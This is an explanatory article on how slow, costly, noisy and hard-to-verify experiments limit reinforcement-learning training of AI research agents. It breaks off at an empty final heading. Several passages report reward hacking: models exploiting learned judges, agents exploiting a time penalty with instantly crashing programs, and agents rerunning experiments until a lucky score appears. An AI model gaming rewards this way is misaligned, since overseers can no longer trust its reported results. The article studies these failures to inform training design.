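# Slow feedback and weak verifiability in machine learning research as limits on training research agents

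## Machine learning research, reinforcement learning and the argument that they fit badly

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their abilities from data and practice instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Machine learning researchers look for better training data, network designs and training procedures. Much of their work now concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Companies then train these models further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks.

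Models already write much of the code at the leading AI companies, and the companies want the same models to take over the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the company's aim to "safely build an automated AI researcher". Such a system would be a research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and interprets machine learning experiments over many steps with little human help. Whether research skill will soon follow coding skill depends a good deal on feedback. A program can pass or fail its tests within seconds, but testing a research idea may take days of computing, and the result may still be misleading. A common argument is that this difference will make research agents much harder to train than coding agents.

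### One research project from start to finish

A project begins with the choice of a problem. For example, a team might decide that its small language models handle Zulu and Basque badly, and that a better selection of training text might help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight machine learning research tasks, includes a similar task. A researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and may pick only 500 million of them to train a model of about 33.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The score is the model's average error in predicting clean text it has never seen. Every language counts equally in the score, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu.

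The researcher next forms a hypothesis, for instance that filtering out spam and menu text matters more than the balance between languages, and then designs an experiment. The first experiment in the example filters nothing, gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens and leaves every training setting at its default. Zulu has too little text to fill its share, so the selection cycles through the Zulu pages more than four times. This run is the baseline for evaluating any later filtering rule.

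Somebody then writes the code, runs the training and reads off nine error figures. If Zulu is still poor, the cause could be the repeated pages, the junk in them, or a model too small for nine languages, and each cause calls for a different next experiment. When a selection rule wins, the team still has to find out whether it wins for a model a thousand times larger, which is usually the model the team cares about. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark leaves out the first and last steps of this sequence, because it supplies the problem ready-made and runs every task on a single graphics processor (GPU).

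For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. They described moving back and forth between these steps in real projects. A bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment starts a small project with its own hypotheses and tests. Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are vital, yet the participants' descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take up most of the time, and one participant estimated that a fairly complex method needs about five rounds of debugging.

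### Implementation and research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn divide this work into implementation (writing code, debugging and running experiments) and research taste (skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes much the same distinction between engineering and research. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides taste into a strategic part, choosing what to pursue, and a tactical part, choosing how to pursue it. In the Zulu example, deciding to work on data selection takes strategic taste, and deciding to run an unfiltered baseline first takes tactical taste.

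A researcher with more taste wastes fewer experiments, so Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. If an expert reaches a certain score after 40 GPU-hours and an agent reaches it after 20, the agent's multiplier is 2. They ran one experiment at a time on one processor, so a multiplier of 2 means that the agent waits half as long on the same hardware, not that half the hardware would be enough.

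A coding mistake often shows up at once because the program crashes or a test fails, but a mistake of taste can go unnoticed for weeks because an experiment on a pointless question may run perfectly. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well agents choose their own experiments, similarly argues that an agent whose experiments have predictable outcomes uses its budget poorly even if it runs every one of them correctly.

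Companies have handed the two kinds of work to agents unevenly. All of Owen's participants expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, and most thought better assistance more likely than full automation of any large task. Two years later, Kanke notes, leading laboratories report that agents write much of their code and support a fast-growing number of experiments. Kanke also cites a risk assessment of agents inside four such laboratories, which found no sign that any of them let agents choose research directions or divide budgets. The participants correctly predicted that implementation would be automated first, but most underestimated how quickly it would happen.

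### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model learns first from a large body of text and then through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, from the first action to the reward, is called an episode.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure for a model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each training step the procedure takes 32 questions and has the model write 16 separate attempts at each. An automatic check then scores every attempt. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code against a set of test cases. A reward that comes from a check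 of this sort is a verifiable reward. The procedure next compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$, the attempt's "advantage", is the number of standard deviations by which that reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts slightly more likely and those of the wrong attempts slightly less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy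 of the model keep the process stable.

Guo and colleagues repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown it how to reason through the problems.

If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. A task that the model always fails is therefore useless for training until something separates the better failures from the worse. The procedure also gives each attempt a single number, which does little to solve the problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame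 for a later reward. Instead, it relies on millions of attempts to average out the errors. In a research episode, an excellent hypothesis followed by a coding slip would be penalized as much as a foolish hypothesis.

Mathematics and coding suit the method because the checks are quick, use few resources and are hard to fool. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) describes right-or-wrong rewards in these fields as simple, reliable and less open to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose). Guo and colleagues decided against using a second neural network to judge attempts at reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. When they later trained a general-purpose version, they needed learned judges for qualities such as helpfulness, but used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer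 exposure risked reward hacking. They wrote that scaling up pure RL "remains an open challenge" for tasks that no reliable check can score.

### The argument

The argument for a long delay has three premises and a conclusion, which serves as a fourth premise in forecasts of AI progress.

1. Recent gains in the skill of AI agents come largely from RL with plentiful, reliable reward.
2. Machine learning research supplies reward that is slow, noisy, dependent on scale and hard to check.
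3. No substitute makes up the shortfall. Scored subtasks do not, nor does imitation of past research, transfer from other skills, or human-like learning from few trials.
4. Automated research therefore arrives well after automated coding.

**Premise 1** has good support. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes how companies scaled up next-token prediction until 2023 and then turned to RL, which brought large gains in mathematics and software work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) attributes that model's performance to scaled-up RL and a large supply of synthetic agent tasks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) isolates the effect of RL better. With about 6,000 training examples, RL alone raised a small open model's score from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests.

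Ord, however, calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL typically needs 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. He attributes the impressive early gains partly to a very low starting point. Models have still kept improving, and on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks they improved faster after December 2025 than before. The section on verifiability returns to premise 1 and discusses what automatic checks can cover.

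**Premise 2** makes four claims, which are covered in order in the sections on slow experiments, noisy results, results that change with scale, and verifiability. Work on training research agents reports at least some of these problems. *ML-Agent* (2025) lists slow collection of experience and complex reward design among its main obstacles. Experience is slow to collect because a single machine learning experiment can take minutes to hours. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that training is often limited more by the difficulty of checking what agents did than by their raw ability. Jaffe and Sherburn built their tasks around a clean, fast score but concede that frontier research rarely has one. Frontier researchers usually have to build their own measure of progress, which is often a flawed proxy for what they care about.

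Slow feedback, however, has been overcome before. Guo and colleagues explained that they had not applied large-scale RL to software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and that their model had gained little there as a result. Within about a year, *Agent Lightning v1.0* reported the gains on software faults given above. The delay turned out to be an engineering problem rather than a property of the field, at least for tests of that length, but training runs that last days are a harder case.

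The argument depends most on Premise 3, which is also the easiest of the three to overturn, because one good substitute would be enough. Ord's 2025 essay gives a reason to take the premise seriously. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries less than a tenth of a bit. An agent may write a million tokens on a long task before it gets that result, while next-token prediction yields perhaps three bits per token. Ord suspects that this is why RL gives models depth in the skills that companies choose to train and much less breadth beyond them. If so, practice at coding would do little for research taste. He also acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that some bits are worth far more than others, and that partial credit could deliver more bits per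 episode.

Others have started building substitutes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned two real research problems into environments where an automated system carries out a model's ideas as GPU experiments. They used the results as the signal for RL and for evolutionary search (keeping and varying the best ideas). The sections on scored parts of research, records of past research, ideas recognised years later and human learning each cover one candidate substitute or one objection to it. The discussion of how current agents perform with and without a clear score also covers transfer from other skills.

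**The conclusion** does not follow from the premises alone. They could all be roughly right and the delay could still be short if several partial substitutes add up. "Well after" is a claim about the length of the delay, and the evidence for it is in the sections on current agents, speed-ups inside AI companies and forecasting models. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project express the delay as the time between two milestones, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher.

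### Obstacles to training an agent and obstacles to using one

Slow experiments make a research agent hard to train, because each reward takes so long to arrive. They also slow research down no matter who does it, so even a fully trained agent with superb taste would have to wait for the training runs in its experiments to end. Arguments about automated research often conflate these two problems.

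A training bottleneck delays the arrival of a capable research agent. A research bottleneck slows human and artificial researchers alike, so it limits how much research speeds up once the agent exists, but it is not in itself a reason to expect the agent later. The shortage of computing power that three of Owen's participants raised is mostly a research bottleneck. Research taste partly offsets it, since an agent with a compute multiplier of 2 gets the same result after half the wait. The lack of an automatic check on whether a problem was worth choosing is mainly a training bottleneck, because an experienced researcher can choose well without such a check, but a training procedure needs one to assign rewards.

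In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka accepts the argument's core claim that finding out which ideas are good depends on "sparse empirical outcomes that happen long after the idea is formulated". But he denies that this slows progress much, because companies can shorten their human researchers' feedback loops by training models to turn instructions into code, run experiments, check for bugs, spot anomalies in data and alert people when a run goes wrong. Each of these tasks has an obvious source of reward or of human keystrokes to imitate, and none requires an autonomous researcher.

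How much that route helps depends on how much of the work it leaves unchanged. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI does the work that takes half of a project's time a hundred times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project runs only about twice as fast. Two of Owen's participants doubted that researchers could hand over even all of the coding, because coding an experiment themselves is part of how researchers come to understand its result.

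## Slow experiments: the time and money behind one reward

Training a research agent on real experiments takes time and money, and a run can have plenty of one but too little of the other. Three quantities matter: feedback latency, which is the time between an action and its reward; compute per episode, which is the number of GPU-hours used by the experiments in one attempt; and the number of sequential updates. A company with more GPUs can run more episodes in parallel, but the updates must still happen in order because each one changes the model that makes the next batch of attempts.

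### A worked example

Suppose an RL run needs 1,000 updates of 64 episodes each, and each episode uses one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn set 40 H100-hours as the compute limit for one attempt at a research task, and price a GPU-hour at $2.50. The run uses 2.56 million GPU-hours and costs $6.4 million. If each update's 64 episodes run in parallel and the update waits for all of them to finish, the run takes 40,000 hours, or about 4.6 years.

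Both figures are a little low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. The bill would be $7.0 million at $2.74 an hour and $9.0 million at $3.53. The 40 hours also exclude time when the GPU sits idle while somebody writes code or thinks. Jaffe and Sherburn allow 120 hours of elapsed time for each attempt, and at that rate 1,000 updates would take almost 14 years.

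The table compares this case with others, again for 1,000 updates of 64 simultaneous episodes at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Source of the reward | GPU-hours per episode | Total wait | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute unit test | 0.02 | 17 hours | under $3,000 |
| 25-minute training run on 8 GPUs | 3.3 | 17 days | $530,000 |
| 40 hours of experiments on 1 GPU | 40 | 4.6 years | $6.4 million |
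| 40 hours of experiments on 250 GPUs | 10,000 | 4.6 years | $1.6 billion |

The unit test needs only an ordinary processor, so even its small bill is an overestimate. A large AI company could easily pay $6.4 million for the 40-hour experiments, but it could not wait 4.6 years for a model that would be obsolete by the time training ended. Latency is therefore the first obstacle when experiments are small. When experiments are large, the company can often shorten the wait by spreading each one over more GPUs. If 1,000 GPUs finished an episode in 10 hours, the wait would fall to about 14 months, but the bill would still be $1.6 billion, so cost would be the first obstacle.

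An episode of 10,000 GPU-hours is reasonable by the field's standards. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) logged the GPU time used by 2,653 experiments. Those on a language model of about 100 million parameters averaged 18 H100-hours each, while those that used RL to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at coding averaged 407. An agent that ran 25 of the RL experiments in one episode would use more than 10,000 H100-hours.

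Extra GPUs shorten an episode only up to a point. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. A company could also use fewer, larger updates. Making 250 updates of 256 episodes each would cost the same and cut the wait to about 14 months. But an update based on four times as many episodes usually improves the model less than four successive updates would, because the same version of the model produces all of those episodes.

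Si and colleagues avoided the wait by keeping the experiments small. In their language-model pre-training task, each update tested 128 ideas at once, with 8 GPUs per idea, and every training run stopped after 25 minutes. If 1,024 GPUs are available at once, the 68 rounds take about 28 hours of experiment time and 29,000 GPU-hours, or some $73,000. But each episode contained only one idea and one experiment, so the agent never had to plan a second experiment from the result of the first. Later sections discuss training in such small environments and why small experiments can mislead.

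### Why asynchronous training favours quick solutions

In the worked example, every update waits for the slowest of 64 episodes. Asynchronous training removes that wait by having many workers run attempts in parallel and send each result to a central learner as soon as it is ready, which keeps the GPUs busy. However, results from quick programs arrive first, and slow programs may hit a time limit and return no result.

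In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write machine learning programs. On one text classification task, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, and stopped trying slower methods that scored higher.

They explain the drift by counting results. In a training period of length $T$, the learner receives roughly

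$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

results from program $x$, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model writes that program and $\Delta t_x$ is its running time. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a one-minute program and a ten-minute program. The one-minute program then supplies ten times as many results and pulls ten times as hard on the model's parameters, even if the two deserve equal credit. The remedy, a duration-aware gradient, multiplies each result's contribution by its running time, which cancels the $\Delta t_x$ in the count:

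$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \Delta t_k \, \nabla \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\, \hat{A}(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

Here $a_k$ is the program the model wrote, $s_k$ is the task and history the model was given, and $\hat{A}$ is the program's advantage (how far its reward exceeded the expected reward). In practice, Yang and colleagues divide the running times by the batch average to avoid very large updates.

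The count formula is right if each kind of program has a fixed share of machine time. If workers instead start a new program whenever they become free, slow and fast programs eventually return results in the same proportions in which they started. The bias then comes from time limits and from quick results changing the model before slow ones arrive. Weighting by duration cannot correct for programs that never return a result. The experiments are consistent with only a partial correction. With the new gradient, the agent found slower and better methods, such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), but its average running time still tended to fall during training.

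### Partial credit from print statements

Yang and colleagues also faced a reward that was too coarse. A program that crashed while saving its answers received no more reward than one that crashed while loading its data, and programs written by a small model crash often.

A frozen copy of the model inserts print statements into each program to mark steps such as importing libraries, loading the data, building a machine learning model, training it and running it on the test data. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each expected message in its output adds 0.1. A program that runs to the end gets its real score, usually between −1 and 1. A program that prints five messages and then crashes therefore gets −9.5, slightly better than total failure and far worse than any working program. The frozen copy inserts the messages because the agent itself could learn to print them without completing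 those steps.

The test used 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle data science competitions. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each task for one to three days on eight A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100). The trained model had the best final score on 8 of the 12 tasks. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a much larger Anthropic model, which was prompted repeatedly but not trained further. Without partial credit, average scores rose more slowly, and some training runs never produced a valid program.

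The result shows that RL can work when a reward takes minutes instead of seconds, but the comparison favored the small model. Its score is the best of 128 attempts after training on that same task, and the same grader produced both the training reward and the final score. The researchers also chose tasks on which the untrained model produced a valid solution at least once in 128 tries. They did not establish whether training on some tasks helps with new ones, as it would need to for a research agent.

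### Rewarding score per unit of time

Yang and colleagues wanted training to stop favouring fast programs. A year later, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, favoured them on purpose. Their objective is the long-run reward per unit of time:

$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{t} r_j\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{t} \delta_j\right]}$$

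In this formula $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$ and $\delta_j$ is the time it took. To pursue the objective, the method replaces each reward with $\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$, where $\hat{\rho}$ estimates how much reward a good agent earns per unit of time. If $\hat{\rho}$ is 0.05 per minute, a program that scores 0.80 in two minutes has an adjusted reward of 0.70, and a program that scores 0.90 in ten minutes has an adjusted reward of 0.40. The method computes $\hat{\rho}$ from the agent's past attempts, so it doesn't need a new set of slow runs before every update.

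The time penalty created a loophole. A program that crashes on its first line scores nothing but uses almost no time, so it can end up with a higher reward than a genuine attempt whose time penalty exceeds its score. Tian and Yang closed the loophole by treating every failed program as if it had used the full time limit and giving it −10.

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B on 22 Kaggle tasks and compared their method with ordinary RL over the same time budget. Their method's mean score was 19.2% better on average, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On one task, ordinary RL led to 1,200 boosted trees that took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while their method led to a logistic regression that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. They also used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on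 eight GPUs. Their agent beat the target loss by a margin 85.7% larger than the baseline's, though the losses themselves differed much less.

Reward per hour is a sensible goal when there are many similar tasks and time saved on one can go to the next, or when the goal is speed itself, as in the speedrun. It suits research that depends on a few exceptional results less well. When Si and colleagues trained on their pre-training task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two easy changes, and by the end 119 were, even though every training run had the same 25-minute limit. Where easy ideas are also quick to test, penalizing time would favor them even more.

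Some experiments are also worth running for what researchers learn from them. The unfiltered baseline in the Zulu example scores poorly, but without it the team could not tell whether any filter helps. An agent that is penalized for time and rewarded for each experiment separately would learn to skip such baselines. Rewarding the project's final result instead would avoid this, but the agent would wait much longer for each reward. A penalty on time also discourages ideas that help only in long training runs.

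### Predicting a result instead of running the experiment

An agent that can predict an experiment's result does not have to run it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could make such predictions, using pairs of ideas from conference papers. Given two methods with the same goal, a model had to predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the pairs. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that searched older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones.

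Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 experts in language processing. On only 45 pairs, the system scored 64.4% and the experts' majority vote 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The best expert on each topic got within two pairs of the system. On unpublished ideas that no model could have seen, the system's accuracy was 63.6%, which is useful for deciding what to try first but too low to replace the experiment. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that small models trained for this kind of comparison match or beat frontier models. They propose using such models as a source of reward for research agents, but have not yet measured how much they help an agent that generates ideas.

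Jaffe and Sherburn set a harder test, in which the model predicts the score itself. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of their tasks. Before each prediction, the model reads the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores. They divide the size of the error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change from one experiment to the next. They cap each error at 2 so a few very large errors do not dominate the average.

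Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. No predictor can reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when rerun. To estimate this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and found that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The true floor is probably somewhat higher, since the estimate leaves out differences in how a coding agent implements the same description. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. Model error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

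On this evidence, for the next several years models will still have to run most experiments to get an exact score. But an agent needs only a good ranking of the candidates to choose its next experiment. Wang and colleagues measured ranking with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order unrelated to the truth. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, averaged 0.506 across five research settings when it had only a description of each, and 0.774 when it could also read results of past experiments from the same setting. Across 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with past results ranked experiments better than the strongest model without them.

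Results from other settings also helped, though less, raising the average correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 across five pre-training settings. But they can mislead a method that only looks for similar cases. In one setting, the starting recipe already used Muon, a recent procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. A statistical method that averages the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the result by 0.018, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, which had read a description of the recipe but had no past results, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

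Better rankings led to better choices in a simulated research project by Wang and colleagues, in which the model picked 24 experiments over eight rounds. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it had past results from the same setting, and 11.6% larger when it had results from other settings. Producing the whole collection of past results first took 171,862 H100-hours, or about $430,000 at $2.50 an hour. An AI company that already runs thousands of experiments gets such records as a by-product.

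Predictions can also stand in for rewards during training. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, point out that one GPU can generate text for many attempts at once, while each attempt's experiment needs its own machine time. They had a frozen copy of the agent's starting model predict each program's score, and ran the experiments for only about 10% of the groups of attempts. They used the real scores to correct systematic errors in the predictions, and gave those scores more weight in the updates when the predictions proved unreliable.

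For an agent with 9 billion parameters, this cut training from 1,174 to 349 GPU-hours. On Kaggle competitions that the agent had not trained on, it reached an average leaderboard percentile of 21.6, compared with 18.8 for ordinary RL with real runs only. Training on predictions alone took 330 GPU-hours and reached 16.1, so including the few real runs added 19 GPU-hours and raised the average by 5.5 percentile points. A 4-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern.

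If the method worked as well for experiments of 10,000 GPU-hours, the $1.6 billion bill in the worked example would fall to about $160 million plus the cost of the predictions. The wait would not shrink in proportion, because each update would still include some real runs. If those runs took 40 hours, 1,000 updates would still take 4.6 years, unless training continued on predictions alone and used the real results as they arrived.

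## Noisy results: telling a real improvement from chance

Running the same experiment twice usually gives two different scores. The standard deviation of the scores over many repeats, written σ, measures the size of this noise. If an idea improves the score by less than σ, a single run can't reliably distinguish it from a useless idea. The reward for an agent that learns from such scores therefore depends partly on luck.

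### Where the noise comes from

Training starts from random parameters and reads the data in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much each affects the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but varying either one alone seems to produce most of the spread.

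Hardware adds noise because computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a GPU adds a long list of numbers can change the total. One GPU usually repeats a calculation exactly, but two generations of GPU need not add in the same order, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one a model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using models that always chose the most probable next token and so should have given the same answers every time. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one 7-billion-parameter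 model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

A test set is also only a sample of the questions it could have contained. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is ±16 points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on RL for language models. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

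Finally, two people can implement the same idea correctly and still get different scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested one model on AIME with two standard evaluation programs, keeping the hardware, seeds and settings the same. The model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. A coding agent that turns a paragraph of instructions into a training run makes many more choices of this kind.

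### How large it is

Pre-training results vary fairly little when researchers average over many tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each on different data. The average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Results vary more when the whole training run is repeated. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline average for a 3-billion-parameter model ranged over 0.5 points across three seeds. Single benchmarks are less reliable than averages. The effect of that paper's method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

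The noise in RL depends heavily on the task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. When AI agents did the post-training in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one measured effect of a training objective was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across three seeds.

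Researchers who report only the test set's sampling error can miss most of the noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published RL methods and found that many of the gains were within the noise. The developers of one family of small models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no significant improvement. It did confirm an improvement for DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% on AIME, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from.

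### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team compares a new method with a baseline and runs each one $n$ times. The difference between the two averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. To detect a true improvement of size $\delta$, the team needs

$$n = \frac{2(z_1 + z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm, where an arm is one of the two methods. The usual choices are $z_1 = 1.96$, which limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_2 = 0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The formula then becomes $n \approx 15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. The last column of the table uses 407 H100-hours a run, the average for the RL experiments that Wang and colleagues logged, at $2.50 an hour.

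| True improvement | Runs per arm | Runs in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 8 | $8,000 |
| σ | 16 | 32 | $33,000 |
| σ/2 | 63 | 126 | $128,000 |
| σ/4 | 251 | 502 | $511,000 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. In Verma's RL experiments, σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain required 16 runs per arm and detecting a 2-point gain required nearly 100.

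Published comparisons rarely come close to these numbers. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions, memory or supporting code without changing the model's parameters. Across 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of their four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Only 6 of the 171 results were averaged over more than one run of the method.

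### The best of many useless experiments

The formula assumes that the team chose its comparison in advance. Research agents usually try many things and keep the best, which biases the result upwards. If an agent runs 20 experiments with the same true quality, the best score will on average be about 1.9σ above the mean. With Verma's σ of 5 points, chance alone produces an apparent gain of more than 9 points, which on average will disappear when somebody reruns the winning experiment.

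Zeng and colleagues found much the same thing when they re-evaluated every intermediate version from 16 runs of two instruction-rewriting methods on Terminal-Bench, eight times per task. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores the methods used to choose between versions, but the change in the new evaluations was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

There were still better instructions for the methods to find. In a separate pool of 100 candidate instructions, choosing the truly best one for each task would have added about 3.3 points beyond what chance could explain. But in another pool of 100, comparing two candidates on a single trial per task identified the better one only 49.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. AI judges that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

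### What noise does to reinforcement learning

RL can learn from rewards that are wrong about individual attempts. Suppose each reward is the attempt's true quality plus an error that averages zero, has standard deviation σ, and is independent of what the agent did. The errors cancel over many attempts, so the average update is still in the right direction, but each update is less precise. If true quality varies between attempts with standard deviation τ, training needs roughly $1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2$ times as many episodes to make updates as precise as they would be without the error. It needs twice as many when σ equals τ, and ten times as many when σ is three times τ.

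Repeating each experiment before rewarding it is usually a poor use of compute in this setting. Running four different attempts once each averages out as much of the error as running one attempt four times, and it lets the agent try more ideas.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how errors in pass-or-fail rewards affect learning. The effect depends on $J$, the share of correct answers that pass the check minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones pass, $J$ is 0.3. The paper predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, no learning when it is zero and a steady decline in performance when it is negative. Experiments on Python programming reproduced the change of direction at zero.

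The theory puts no limit on training time, but real runs have a budget. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at $J = 0.3$ the programming model ended at about 15% or 16%, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Other models tolerated more noise. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory does not predict.

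Noise does more harm when the agent can choose which run's score to submit. An agent that runs a useless method twice and submits the better score gains 0.56σ on average, more than it would gain from one run of a method that is truly 0.5σ better. Training then rewards rerunning until a lucky score appears, as some agents did in the InnovationEval benchmark. It also favours unstable methods, because their lucky scores are higher. More training episodes strengthen the rerunning habit, because the bonus for it does not average to zero.

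### Remedies and what they cost

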